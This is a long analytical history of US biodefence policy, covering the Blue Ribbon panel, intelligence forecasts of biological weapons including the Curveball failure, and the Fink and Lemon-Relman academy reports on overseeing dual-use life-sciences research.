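A group of former officials and legislators formed the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense in 2014, without a mandate from Congress or the president. According to the panel's 2015 report, *A National Blueprint for Biodefense*, the Hudson Institute and the Potomac Institute for Policy Studies hosted it, and universities, foundations and companies funded it. Joseph Lieberman, who had chaired the Senate's homeland security committee, and Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, led the panel. Another member, former congressman James Greenwood, ran the biotechnology industry's trade association at the time, which matters because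 some of the panel's proposals would have increased government spending on new drugs and vaccines.

The panel held public meetings, interviewed selected people and did its own research. Its subject was wider than the two earlier commissions' because it covered natural outbreaks as well as attacks. Its report, published in October 2015, contained 33 recommendations and about 100 specific actions.

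The problems identified by the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense were mostly organisational. According to the Homeland Security Digital Library's summary of the findings, *U.S. Falls Dangerously Short on Biodefense*, the federal government spent almost $80 billion on biodefense between 2001 and 2014. Yet no one person led the effort, no plan covered all of it, and no single budget showed where the money went. In its preface, the panel called the lack of strong leadership at the highest level "the root cause" of the country's vulnerability. It recommended putting the vice president in charge, because agencies that ignore one another may still answer to the White House.

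Testimony alone cannot establish a "root cause." The witnesses could describe agencies working at cross purposes, but to show that a single leader would have produced better results for the same money, the panel would have needed a comparison, perhaps with another country or with a field where the US government had appointed one. Just Security, an online law and policy journal, welcomed the recommendations but argued that they left gaps in defenses against attacks and natural diseases.

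The Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense (2019) kept a list of its successes, and some entries are overstated. For example, the list includes a letter in which two members of Congress cited the panel's work. It also includes extra money in the 2016 budget for state health emergency programmes, although that budget year had begun nearly four weeks before the panel published.

Congress required a national biodefense strategy in a defence law of December 2016, and the Trump administration published it in September 2018. The strategy covered natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate attacks together, as the Blue Ribbon Study Panel on Biodefense had wanted. But the administration put the secretary of health and human services in charge of the steering committee, not the vice president. One cabinet secretary has little power over another, so this only partly addressed the panel's central complaint,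 the lack of central leadership. In February 2020 the Government Accountability Office found that the agencies still had no clear process for making joint decisions.

The panel never disbanded, and it later renamed itself the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense. Its 2024 edition of the *Blueprint* has 36 recommendations and 185 actions. In September 2025 the commission moved to the Atlantic Council, a foreign-policy institute in Washington. The Atlantic Council's *About the commission* lists its recent publications, which include a study of toxins and a paper for the 25th anniversary of the anthrax letters, arguing that the country is still not ready for a biological attack. In July 2026 the commission added artificial intelligence to its technology programme as the sixteenth priority, treating it as both a source of danger and a means of defence (*AI is the next major biodefense tech priority*,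 2026).

### Judging readiness by testimony

All three bodies spent more effort on government than on biology, covering who was in charge, who had the money and whether agencies talked to one another. Only the Gilmore panel began with a long study of why terrorists might or might not succeed, and by its second year it too had moved on to offices, budgets and training. The focus on government was partly due to the members' backgrounds, since former officials and emergency managers can judge a chain of command better than a new laboratory technique.

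Testimony is a reasonable way to assess preparedness. A fire commander knows whether his crews have the right equipment, and a state epidemiologist knows how long a laboratory takes to return a result. A computer model would have to get those facts from the same people. But witnesses often speak for agencies that want larger budgets, and a commission has no fixed rule for weighing one witness against another. Some commissioners were also judging systems they had once run, which gave them inside knowledge but also reasons to be lenient about parts of those systems. Donna Shalala, a member of the Blue Ribbon panel, had been secretary of health and human services while the department's bioterrorism budget was rising from $7 million towards $230 million. Tom Ridge had led the Department of Homeland Security in its first two years.

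Natural epidemics can test judgements about readiness, and the coronavirus pandemic did so in 2020, when the United States ran short of diagnostic tests and masks and its agencies struggled to coordinate. This fits what the Blue Ribbon panel had written five years earlier. *Biodefense in Crisis*, published by the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense in March 2021, reviewed which of the commissioners' 2015 recommendations the government had carried out and how the rest might have changed the early response. The commissioners were assessing their own recommendations, and no one can test whether putting the vice president in charge would have improved the response. The pandemic also left open how likely a deliberate attack was, the question on which the Gilmore panel and the Graham-Talent commissioners had differed most.

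## Intelligence forecasts of advanced biological weapons, 1997 to 2016

The Graham-Talent commissioners took much of their evidence from intelligence officials, whose agencies had for several years been issuing unclassified statements about weapons that genetic engineering might make possible. These statements are more about the future than the present, and few give a date. They also overlap with the worst American intelligence failure on biological weapons, over Iraq. A presidential commission later read the secret files on Iraq, so outsiders can see how analysts reached their judgement.

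### The JASON study and the 2001 memorandum

In the summer of 1997 JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists who advise the Defense Department and other agencies, studied what modern biology might add to the biological weapons threat. Earlier assessments had relied mainly on what past state programmes had achieved, but JASON asked what molecular biology would soon make possible. Steven Block, the biophysicist who led the study, then published an unclassified essay that brought the subject to readers outside government. The study was important mostly for raising this question, which the intelligence agencies addressed in every later statement.

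The first of those statements was *The Biological Warfare Threat*, a seven-page CIA memorandum dated 2 January 2001 and overseen by the National Intelligence Council's officer for science and technology. The Senate's intelligence committee had asked for something it could discuss in public, and six intelligence bodies reviewed the text. The memorandum reported that more countries and groups had or wanted biological weapons, that the weapons were becoming more lethal, and that programmes were becoming harder to detect.

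The analysts counted "more than a dozen" states with offensive programmes or active plans for them. They named five (Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea and Syria) and expressed concern about Russia, so readers could not check the rest of the count. They were more cautious about terrorists, whom they expected to go on relying mainly on conventional weapons. They said preparing and using biological agents was harder than some popular writing suggested, but they thought many more groups could carry out a small attack intended to frighten people.

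The memorandum gave no timeframe more specific than "the coming years", and the anthrax letters followed within nine months. The letters killed few people and frightened many, as the analysts had expected of an attack by someone other than a state. The possible attackers they had in mind were foreign governments, Osama bin Laden's network, a Japanese cult and "lone militants". The FBI eventually blamed a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, although an academy panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish who was responsible.

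### *The Darker Bioweapons Future*

In November 2003 the CIA published *The Darker Bioweapons Future*, a two-page paper with a more alarming message. The agency's Strategic Assessments Group had wanted to hear from biologists, and the National Academy of Sciences convened a panel of them at a workshop. CIA staff then wrote the paper from that discussion.

Despite the academy's involvement, the document was not a consensus study. CIA staff chose what to report, and they did not name the scientists or say how many had attended. They attributed some claims to "most panelists" and others to a single expert, and they used verbs such as "claimed" and "asserted", which leave it unclear whether the agency agreed.

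The panel's main claim was that advances in biology could produce a much more dangerous class of weapon, with some effects "worse than any disease known to man". One expert compared the life sciences to computing in the 1960s, on the verge of transforming the century. The scientists cited three recent experiments as proof that some of the necessary knowledge already existed. In one, Australian researchers had accidentally made a mouse virus more virulent. The panel also described several kinds of engineered agent that might appear "over the next decade and beyond", and warned that their variety would make it almost impossible to prepare a defence against each. The panel was more hopeful about treatment because researchers were looking for ways to strengthen the body's general response to disease, which would help against many agents at once.

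The panel concluded that the traditional ways of monitoring weapons programmes "could prove inadequate" for biological weapons. A country that wants a nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium and specialised plants to make it, which inspectors and satellites can look for. Biological work has no such signature, because its equipment and techniques are dual-use. Much of the knowledge is also public, and it was growing too fast for an agency to track who had learned what. The panel thought intelligence agencies would need more information from people and a closer relationship with biologists. One panellist imagined the whole profession as "a living sensor web" that would alert the government to worrying advances.

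The panel's reasoning about knowledge is sound, but the panel too readily assumed that knowledge leads to weapons. Trained researchers in proper laboratories carried out all three experiments, and their publications did not pass on their tacit knowledge. If tacit knowledge is scarcer than published knowledge, there are fewer people to watch than the panel implied. The proposed web of biologists could report new techniques, but few of its members would ever meet anyone planning an attack.

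By the end of 2013, a decade after the workshop, nobody had publicly identified an attack with any of the engineered agents the panel described. The forecast has no end date because it included the words "and beyond". Its account of the science has proved more accurate, since laboratories became able to read, write and alter genetic material much more cheaply.

### Iraq and the Robb-Silberman Commission

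When the CIA published the panel's call for more information from human sources, its view of one supposed biological programme already depended mostly on one man, an Iraqi chemical engineer code-named Curveball. He had told a foreign intelligence service that Iraq was making biological agents in mobile factories. The service passed on his reports but refused to let American officers question him directly. The Defense Intelligence Agency distributed almost 100 of the reports between January 2000 and September 2001.

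The October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, written as the government prepared for war, included the claim that Iraq had biological weapons and mobile facilities, according to *Case Study*, the Iraq chapter of the commission's report. The following February, Secretary of State Colin Powell made much the same claim to the United Nations Security Council. He relied mainly on Curveball, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that collects declassified records. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had destroyed its stocks in 1991 and 1992 and had done no research on biological agents since.

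In February 2004, President Bush appointed a commission led by Charles Robb, a former Democratic senator, and Laurence Silberman, a federal appeals judge. It reported in March 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements on Iraqi weapons, as the Arms Control Association noted. It also traced how their judgement on Iraq's biological weapons became firmer over five years.

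| Date | What analysts concluded | Main new information |
|---|---|---|
| 1997 | Iraq was hiding parts of its programme and would probably wait before restarting production | Iraq's admissions of 1995 |
| 1999 | Iraq was "revitalizing" the programme and probably working to produce agents | None reliable on production; inspectors had left in 1998 |
| December 2000 | One credible source suggested production, but analysts could not confirm it | Curveball's first reports |
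| October 2001 | Iraq was still producing at least three agents | More reports from Curveball |
| October 2002 | Iraq "has" biological weapons, with "high confidence" | One report each from three other sources |

The last three sources added very little. One later withdrew his story. The Defense Intelligence Agency had issued a notice that another was a fabricator, but analysts began using his report again two months later. The CIA withdrew Curveball's reports as fabrications in May 2004, more than a year after the Iraq War began.

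The commissioners blamed collectors as well as analysts. OnTheIssues' *Report of the Commission on Intelligence on WMDs* (2005), a page of excerpts, includes their findings that the Defense Intelligence Agency had not even tried to validate Curveball and that analysts were "unduly wedded" to a source who supported what they already assumed. Curveball's influence spread to topics on which he claimed no inside knowledge, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*.

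The assumption was an understandable reaction to an earlier underestimate. Before the 1991 Gulf War, American agencies thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. In 1995 Iraq admitted to about 30,000. Analysts were determined not to be fooled again, and when they found little evidence after 1998, they suspected that Iraq was hiding it well. The January 2001 memorandum reflects this suspicion. It stated without qualification that Iraq retained an offensive capability "of undetermined size", and added that Iraq was probably using the inspectors' absence to expand. These judgements were wrong, and some of the memorandum's statements about the other named countries may have been wrong too. The commissioners thought American knowledge of Iran's and North Korea's weapons was not much better than its knowledge of Iraq's.

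The commission also found too little biological expertise inside the agencies and proposed a standing group of scientific advisers, along with fellowships to bring in biologists. A year later, the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences* (2006) recommended that Congress create an independent advisory group of this kind by law. More biologists would have helped the agencies judge what a programme could do. It is less clear that they would have exposed Curveball, whose account was technically possible but false. An officer allowed to interview him might have done more.

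### The forecast for 2020

In December 2004 the National Intelligence Council published *Mapping the Global Future*, a long-range forecast, after consulting nongovernmental experts around the world. In its chapter on insecurity, *Mapping the Global Future* said that bioterrorism seemed to suit small, well-informed groups, whose laboratory might be no bigger than a kitchen, and that "terrorist use of biological agents is therefore likely". It also expected most attacks to remain conventional. This is a looser prediction than the one people usually remember, of a major biological attack by 2020.

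The forecast's wording changed as others repeated it. Government Executive's *Biological attack likely by 2020, report warns* (January 2005) stayed close to the original, reporting that a terrorist group was likely to carry out a biological attack by 2020. The 2006 academy committee, summarising the same report, wrote of "a major terrorist attack". The council did not use the word "major" in its discussion of terrorism, although it did say it feared mass casualties. The 1993 casualty figures lost their conditions in a similar way, but adding "major" also affects whether the forecast counts as having come true.

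Terrorists had carried out no major biological attack by the end of 2020, so the academy committee's version of the forecast was wrong. The National Intelligence Council's version is harder to judge. The Biological Weapons Convention covers ricin, so if the people who posted the ricin letters of 2013 count as terrorists, the council's forecast came true, though in a form that hardly anyone had worried about. The council also correctly expected terrorists to use "readily available" chemical weapons. By 2016 the director of national intelligence was telling senators that nonstate groups were using chemicals as weapons in Syria and Iraq.

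The council's political forecasts were more accurate. It expected more scattered Islamist groups to replace al-Qaida by 2020, and thought the war in Iraq would train a new generation of fighters. Islamic State, which grew out of the Iraqi insurgency, fits that forecast well. But the council had judged a biological attack likely because the laboratory needed could be small, without showing that any of these groups could do the laboratory work.

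### Leitenberg's objection

Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control scholar at the University of Maryland, thought officials had been making that kind of leap for years. In *Assessing the Biological Weapons and Bioterrorism Threat*, a monograph published by a US Army institute in December 2005, Leitenberg (2005) observed that the government had appropriated almost $30 billion against bioterrorism within four years "in the absence of virtually any threat analysis". He asked what particular groups had tried to do and how far they had got.

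Leitenberg concluded that terrorist groups had made very little progress towards biological weapons. American forces in Afghanistan had found that al-Qaida spent several years seeking the knowledge and means to make biological agents, but he judged the effort rudimentary. He also disputed the official claim that more and more states were starting programmes, arguing that the number had fallen since the end of the Cold War. Government exercises troubled him because they featured terrorists with abilities that no real group had shown. The Carnegie Endowment's *Exaggerating the Threat of Bioterrorism* (2006), which called his monograph a "must-read", reported that the attackers in one 2005 exercise used a preparation that neither the American nor the Soviet programme had ever achieved. Participants who practised responding to such an attack were likely to come away thinking it plausible.

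Leitenberg (2006) went further in a newspaper article, *Bioterrorism, hyped*, writing that people were exaggerating the risk "systematically and deliberately". A claim of deliberate exaggeration needs evidence about motives, but his case does not depend on it, since sincere officials can also mistake a technical possibility for a plan. He also overstated the lack of threat analysis, because the Gilmore panel had published one in 1999, though the government did not take it into account in its later spending.

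He wanted the money to go towards pandemic influenza, which he said could kill hundreds of millions of people. That figure is a worst case, of the kind he objected to when others used it, but influenza pandemics, unlike large bioterrorist attacks, have happened several times in the past century or so. The coronavirus pandemic, which killed millions from 2020, was not influenza, but it was much closer to the danger he described than to the one rehearsed in the exercises.

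Officials who disagreed with him could reasonably reply that states and terrorists hide these programmes, so a lack of evidence offers little reassurance. This follows from the third trend in the 2001 memorandum. The Soviet Union ran the largest programme in history for years while outsiders had only suspicions. Iraq concealed most of its production until 1995, and al-Qaida's efforts became fully known only after an army had overrun its bases.

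How much reassurance a fruitless search gives depends on how likely the search was to succeed. Suppose an analyst begins by thinking there is a 20 percent chance that a group has a secret programme. A search would find a real programme 30 percent of the time and would never raise a false alarm. (All these numbers are invented.) If the search finds nothing, the chance that the programme exists is:

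(0.2 × 0.7) ÷ (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8) ≈ 0.15

An analyst learns little from finding nothing if the search was unlikely to detect a real programme. If the search would have found one 90 percent of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance that a programme exists to about 2 percent. The officials' reply is therefore strong for a closed state with its own research institutes, where outsiders see almost nothing. It is weaker for al-Qaida after 2001, when the United States had captured many of its members, documents and camps.

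The reply also doesn't justify treating a lack of evidence as evidence of guilt. An analyst who takes every fruitless search as a sign of skilful concealment will never lower the estimate. American analysts came close to doing this with Iraq between 1998 and 2002, and they would have done better to require evidence about a particular programme, as Leitenberg did.

### The statements of 2008 and 2016

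The council's next long forecast, *Global Trends 2025*, appeared in November 2008, a few weeks before the Graham-Talent commission made its own prediction. It listed among the greatest concerns that terrorists might acquire biological agents and use them to cause mass casualties. Nobody had done so by the end of 2025, but this does not disprove the forecast, which said only that it might happen. The report also described how a new respiratory disease could cause a pandemic, perhaps starting in a crowded part of China where people lived close to animals. That passage looked far-sighted when COVID-19 emerged eleven years later, though scientists and intelligence agencies still disagree about how the coronavirus first infected people.

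On 9 February 2016 James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, gave the Senate Intelligence Committee his annual survey of threats. The section of his written statement on weapons of mass destruction covered North Korea's nuclear test, Russian missiles and chemical attacks in Syria. It ended with a paragraph on genome editing, the precise alteration of an organism's DNA, which had become much easier since 2012.

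Clapper's claims about genome editing were modest. He thought that research in countries with "different regulatory or ethical standards" from the West's probably increased the risk that someone would create harmful biological agents. He said deliberate or accidental misuse might have serious economic and security effects because the technique was cheap and spreading fast. He also noted that many biologists were worried about altering human embryos, eggs or sperm, because children would inherit the changes. He said researchers would probably continue to have trouble getting the results they wanted.

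Clapper named no country, group or weapon, and he gave no date. Much of the alarm came from the paragraph's position, directly after a list of missiles and poison gas. His office, ODNI, later published nearly the same words on a web page, *Biological Warfare*. The heading there suggests a weapon even more strongly, but the text describes none.

The clearest later case of the misuse he described came in November 2018, when the Chinese researcher He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos. The experiment had nothing to do with weapons. Scientists around the world condemned it, and a Chinese court sent He Jiankui to prison the following year.

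## The 2004 academy report on dual-use research

In October 2003, a month before the CIA published *The Darker Bioweapons Future*, a committee of the National Academies proposed a way for biologists to review their own most worrying experiments. The National Research Council, the academies' operating arm, published the committee's report as *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (2004). It is usually called the Fink report, after the committee's chairman, Gerald Fink of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Commissions and intelligence analysts had asked who might attack and with what. Fink's committee assumed the danger was real and asked which experiments should get a second opinion beforehand, and who should give it.

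According to *Oversight of Dual-Use Biological Research* (Shea, 2007), a briefing for Congress, the committee met between April 2002 and January 2003. Its members worked in fields including molecular biology, virology, laboratory safety, law, bioethics and defence policy. Their task was to review the American rules for research on pathogens and potentially dangerous biotechnology, judge whether those rules could prevent destructive uses, and recommend changes that would still let legitimate research go on. The review covered government laboratories, universities and companies.

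The committee's charge did not mention publication, but the members decided they had to address it. Shortly before their first meeting, the White House had announced a renewed interest in controlling "sensitive but unclassified" information. Biologists feared that officials might use this category to restrict papers that contained no secrets.

### The papers of 2001 and 2002

Three scientific papers had made the question urgent. The first, published in February 2001, reported the Australian work on a mouse virus that the CIA's panel also cited. In 2002 American journals published a laboratory synthesis of poliovirus and a comparison of the smallpox virus with the virus used to vaccinate against it. By then the anthrax letters had changed how people read such papers. According to *Securing Life Sciences Research in an Age of Terrorism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, officials were saying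 that the attacker was probably a microbiologist based in the United States, which raised doubts about whether scientists in general could be trusted.

The poliovirus paper caused the most political trouble. Dave Weldon, a Republican congressman from Florida, introduced a resolution criticising its publication and urging scientists and editors to show restraint. The resolution did not pass.

The committee thought the poliovirus work contributed little to virology and gave a bioterrorist no obvious advantage. It judged the risks of the other two papers "certainly greater" but did not conclude that the journals should have rejected them. The Australian researchers had asked colleagues whether to submit their paper, the journal's reviewers had raised no security concern, and the editor had reviewed the decision after the outcry and stood by it. The committee thought publication had warned other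 scientists of a danger that might arise deliberately or by accident, and had given them time to work on treatments.

The committee also argued that the mouse-virus paper contained little technical information that was not already in print. The committee's own description of the central finding as "somewhat surprising" weakens that argument, because the paper confirmed a result that readers could only have guessed from earlier work. The case for publication therefore rests mainly on the benefit to defenders, which is harder to measure.

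### From dangerous microbes to experiments worth reviewing

American laws passed in 2001 and 2002 already required laboratories to register select agents, barred certain people from possessing them and set rules for physical security. The committee supported these laws but warned that overly strict rules could lead legitimate laboratories to give up the work. The laws controlled who could hold a microbe, but the committee was also worried about what researchers learn. The Australian virus posed no danger to people, so a list of human pathogens would not have covered the experiment.

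The committee therefore defined seven classes of "experiments of concern" that informed scientists should discuss before the work is done or, failing that, before it is published in full. These experiments would show how to make a vaccine fail, or would make a microbe resistant to the drugs used against it, more harmful, better at spreading, able to infect new kinds of host, able to escape diagnosis or detection, or usable as a weapon. The classes cover diseases of animals and plants as well as people.

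The committee proposed reviewing projects in the seven classes and did not propose banning any of them. Most research on disease-causing microbes tries to find out what makes them harmful, so the classes overlap with much of ordinary medical science. The committee also expected such cases to become more common because of government spending. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, had just received $1.5 billion for biodefence, and the committee thought this kind of work was likely to pose the most severe dual-use dilemmas.

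The committee deliberately kept the list short. It considered only microbes and their products, left out scenarios that seemed improbable, and expected later reviewers to add to the list. The academies' next committee on the subject, which reported in 2006, looked at a much wider range of technologies.

Sorting experiments by their results is difficult because nobody knows the results in advance. The Australian researchers were trying to make mice infertile as a form of pest control. If someone had asked them beforehand whether their project would make a virus more harmful, they might well have said no. The committee maintained that a specialist could have predicted the effect from earlier publications. If so, a reviewer using the classes would have flagged the experiment only if they knew that literature better than the applicants did.

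### The proposed system

The committee built its system on the existing oversight of gene-splicing research, which biologists already knew. In 1975 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to discuss the hazards of splicing genes from one species into another, and NIH issued guidelines the following year. Any institution that received NIH money for gene-splicing research had to run a local biosafety committee, and by 2003 about 400 had registered.

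The committee proposed that review start with the scientist. Professional societies would teach their members about misuse, and codes of ethics would include a duty to avoid contributing to biological warfare or terrorism. A researcher planning an experiment would state, on the existing form for the local biosafety committee, whether the work fell into one of the seven classes.

The local committee would then weigh the likely benefits against the dangers. It would refuse anything that existing guidelines forbade, let most of the rest proceed, and send the doubtful cases to NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, a national panel that had reviewed gene-splicing work since the 1970s. The panel could approve the project, advise against it or suggest a safer design, and NIH's director might make the final decision. The panel would also have to turn the seven broad classes into guidance detailed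 enough for local committees to use.

As another check, the committee wanted journal editors to consider security when they reviewed papers, because publication spreads a result more widely than anything else. It placed most of the burden on earlier stages, since colleagues often hear about results at conferences long before a manuscript reaches an editor. Editors of leading journals had issued a joint statement on the subject in February 2003, and the committee hoped that others would follow them. It rejected formal government regulation at the publication stage.

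The committee proposed a new National Science Advisory Board for Biodefense that would bring scientists and security experts together. The board would update the seven classes, advise on the select-agent list, help editors who asked about difficult manuscripts, and warn the government of new dangers early enough for researchers to develop countermeasures. The committee did not estimate what the whole system would cost, but it expected the board to need about as much money as the government's vaccine advisory committee, which cost roughly $300,000 a year including staff.

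The last element the committee proposed was an International Forum on Biosecurity, which a body such as the World Health Organization might sponsor, to work towards common standards. The committee thought American rules would ultimately provide "little protection" if other countries did not adopt similar ones, since the skills and equipment existed worldwide. No intergovernmental organisation then had authority to issue guidelines on the misuse of biological research.

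### Self-governance or law

The committee preferred voluntary arrangements wherever they seemed workable, mainly because the risks of research are hard to judge by rules set in advance. Whether a study of microbial virulence is worth its risks depends on details that only specialists understand, and even an expert in one branch of biology may misjudge another. The committee also feared that scientists would abandon biodefence research if officials could restrict results under vague categories. At that time it thought this danger "significantly greater" than the danger from the accidental publication of something harmful.

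The 2004 report could also cite experience with the gene-splicing guidelines. They were strict at first, and NIH relaxed them several times as evidence accumulated, without any reported case of disease caused by an engineered microbe. Because scientists had drawn up the rules, they could revise them quickly.

The Asilomar precedent fits deliberate misuse less well than the committee suggested, because the meeting dealt only with accidents, as one of the committee's footnotes acknowledges. An accident happens in or near the laboratory responsible for it, and people soon find out. A terrorist who misuses a published result may do so years later, in another country, without leaving any sign of which paper helped. A local committee that hears of no misuse therefore cannot tell whether it chose well, whereas the people who relaxed the gene-splicing rules had evidence of safety.

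Critics concentrated on the local committees. Volunteers usually staff these committees, which were set up to protect laboratory workers and the surrounding environment, not to judge how others might misuse results. Fink's committee conceded that many local committees would need more specialists in immunology, virology, pathology and epidemiology. According to Shea, the Sunshine Project, a group that campaigned against biological weapons, argued in 2004 that many did not rigorously oversee even current work. Others pointed out that researchers and their universities want their projects to succeed, and so may be slow to see how someone else could misuse them.

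A broad definition of worrying research gives local committees so many proposals to read that they may only skim them, while a narrow one leaves them time to read carefully but may exclude the proposal that matters. Shea described this trade-off when discussing the later official criteria, and it applies equally to the seven classes.

Fink's committee wanted every experiment in the seven classes reviewed, including privately funded work, but it did not propose a law to require this. The gene-splicing guidelines bound only institutions that took federal money, and the usual penalty for breaking them was to lose that money. Some companies followed the guidelines by choice, but that penalty could not affect a company without federal funding.

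Such a law could have required every laboratory to submit certain projects for review and left the decisions to scientists. Congress had already applied the rules on possessing select agents to private and public laboratories alike. The committee's arguments against regulation are good reasons to let scientists make the judgements but much weaker reasons to let some laboratories skip the review.

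### The advisory board

The government adopted the committee's idea of a board first. On 4 March 2004 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) announced the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), using "Biosecurity" where the committee had proposed "Biodefense". The board could have up to 25 voting members, from fields including plant health and law enforcement, and non-voting members from at least 15 federal agencies. HHS (2004) credited the academies' report with highlighting the need for more oversight. But NSABB's *Frequently Asked Questions* called the report "not the only stimulus", since the administration had begun its own study before the report appeared.

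Months after the announcement, Miller (2004) found in *Biosecurity a no-show* that the board had no members and had never met. HHS named 24 people to it in the last week of June 2005 (CIDRAP News, *HHS sets up board to combat misuse of biotech research*, 2005), and they first met on 30 June.

The NSABB could give advice but could not approve, refuse or stop an experiment. Boyd-Anderson noted in *U.S. Creates Advisory Board for Biosecurity* that its remit excluded independent commercial laboratories and classified government research. She reported that some advocates of stronger biosecurity saw the board as at best a first step and at worst a source of false security. The government had not yet created the review system that the board was meant to advise, and the board told local biosafety committees that their duties had not changed.

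Two papers in 2005 showed how far journals would go in governing themselves. That summer the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, the academy's journal, delayed a study of a hypothetical attack on the food supply and then published it over HHS's objections. The study had not used federal money. In the autumn the HHS secretary asked the new board about a paper on the reconstructed influenza virus of 1918. The board unanimously favoured publishing it with an editorial on the security questions. Donald Kennedy, the editor of *Science*, complained about an "11th-hour intervention" and wrote that he would have published the paper even if the board had objected, unless the government had classified it. A companion paper came out in *Nature*, which is British, so no American board could have stopped its publication.

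### The policy of 2012

Routine federal review of experiments came eight years later. On 29 March 2012, during the NSABB's first contested case, over bird influenza research, the government issued a policy on "dual use research of concern". It required federal agencies to regularly review the research they funded or carried out. According to HHS, it covered 15 agents and toxins and seven categories of experiment. The categories are based on the committee's seven classes, with some regrouping and changes.

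The government also brought back the list of microbes. The category of experiment mattered only if a project involved one of the 15 listed agents. This kept the number of reviews manageable, but it undid much of the committee's shift in focus from microbes to experiments. Neither the Australian mouse virus nor poliovirus is on the list, so the policy would not have covered two of the three experiments that had made the question urgent in 2002.

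Local review came later still. The U.S. government (2013) issued draft rules for it in February 2013, nearly ten years after Fink's committee had recommended it, and explained that it was limiting the requirements because such oversight would be "a new undertaking for many institutions". The final rules followed in September 2014 and applied to institutions that received federal money for life-sciences research. According to the University of North Texas' *Regulatory Background*, these institutions had to check all their work on the listed agents, however it was funded, and report worrying privately funded projects to NIH. The rules still did not cover companies that received no federal money.

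In 2024 the government replaced both policies with a single one, which again covered federally funded research. An executive order in May 2025 required agencies to revise or replace that policy. As of June 2026, the *Dual Use Research of Concern Oversight Policy Framework* page from ASPR, the HHS emergency preparedness office, still listed the new version as forthcoming.

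## The 2006 Lemon-Relman report on globalization and new threats

While the government was still choosing members for the board that Fink's committee had proposed, another academy committee was studying the wider question of how new technology, spreading through many countries, might change the biological threat over the next five to ten years. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, two arms of the academies, ran the study under contracts with federal agencies that included the Department of Homeland Security and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The report, *Globalization, Biosecurity, and the Future of the Life Sciences*, came out early in 2006. It is usually called the Lemon-Relman report, after the committee's co-chairs, Stanley Lemon of the University of Texas Medical Branch and David Relman of Stanford University.

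The committee's charge was to examine where research was heading and judge how others might turn the results to hostile use, especially by combining several technologies. It was also to identify what would enable individuals, organisations or countries to master these technologies, and to recommend the knowledge and tools that security officials, scientists and health services would need to anticipate, prevent or respond to an attack.

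Fink's committee had dealt with the oversight and publication of American research but conceded that national rules alone would achieve little. Lemon and Relman's committee started from that problem. Its members included scholars from Britain, Canada and India, and it held a workshop in Cuernavaca, Mexico, in September 2004 to hear how scientists elsewhere saw the risks. The committee also covered fields not usually considered biology, such as materials science and nanotechnology, the engineering of structures a few billionths of a metre across. It counted careless use as a danger, although the official definition of threat requires an adversary who means harm.

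### The refusal to rank

The committee declined to write a ranked list of future threats, although it knew many readers would expect one. It reasoned that the useful life of such a list "would likely be measured in months, not years," and that science was moving too fast for "any committee" to make a formal assessment of future risk. Its main example was RNA interference, a way of silencing chosen genes. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, the technique met with doubt and criticism only a year before *Science* magazine named it the breakthrough of 2002. New uses for it appeared even while the committee was meeting.

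The argument depends on how quickly a ranking goes out of date, which the committee asserted but did not measure. In an example with invented numbers, an agency that can closely watch only three of twelve fields, and picks them at random, has a 25 percent chance of watching the one that later matters. Suppose that experts' top three would include that field 60 percent of the time at first. If that figure fell by ten points a year, the ranking would still beat a random choice after three years. If it fell by ten points a month, the ranking would be no better than a random choice within four months. Even then, the agency could ask the experts again, and the committee itself wanted "regular and deliberate reassessments" of new technology.

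The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council committee conceded that agencies with limited budgets need a list of priorities, and that officials might need several, for research, disease surveillance, countermeasures and intelligence. By declining to draw one up, the committee left the job to people who mostly knew less biology than its members did.

The committee's better reason for caution about ranking was that an official list tends to stay in use after it stops being accurate, and people stop looking for whatever is not on it. But a ranking with a date and a planned revision would have addressed much of that concern and let later readers check the committee's judgement. The technology chapter highlights fields likely to have obvious or large effects soon, but the committee did not rank them. In 2018 another academy committee decided to produce a ranking.

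### Four groups of technology

In place of a ranking, the committee sorted technologies by what their users were trying to achieve.

| Group | Purpose | Peaceful example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquiring new diversity | Make or collect a great variety of molecules, then pick out the useful ones | Finding a better industrial enzyme |
| Directed design | Make one particular thing that the scientist has specified in advance | Designing a drug to fit its target |
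| Understanding and manipulating biological systems | Learn how cells and bodies work as wholes, and change how they work | Silencing a gene to learn what it does |
| Production, delivery and packaging | Make biological products and get them to where they are needed | Growing medicines in plants |

The committee grouped the technologies to draw attention to what they had in common, including the advances that many of them relied on. A company that searches a million new molecules for a medicine doesn't need to know in advance what the right one looks like, but it does need a fast way to test them all. Following advances in rapid testing is therefore a way to follow much of the first group at once. A company that designs a medicine needs to understand the target first, so better knowledge of how the body works directly helps design. The committee also hoped the scheme would help analysts predict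 new technologies and notice when two of them, harmless or useful on their own, might do something unexpected together.

The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council acknowledged that the selection of technologies was small and possibly biased, and that several belonged in more than one group. A more serious limitation is that the groups follow the purposes of legitimate researchers, so they cover nearly all of modern biology. The scheme does not indicate which group should worry a government most, or who might misuse the technologies. This vagueness has also helped the scheme to last. CRISPR, which made genome editing much easier from 2012, fits under directed design without any change to the headings.

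### Lists of agents and the body's own regulation

The committee also argued against relying on lists of dangerous microbes. The US select-agent list began with a 1996 law, and Congress tightened the rules after the 2001 attacks. According to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council, American biodefence programmes concentrated on a small number of agents, partly because states had developed them as weapons in the twentieth century. The list could not include organisms that nobody had yet made, or the many active molecules that drug researchers identify every year. The committee wanted officials to consider what makes a pathogen or toxin dangerous, and how new technology might change those properties. It did not propose abolishing the list, and it expected most of the listed agents to remain dangerous.

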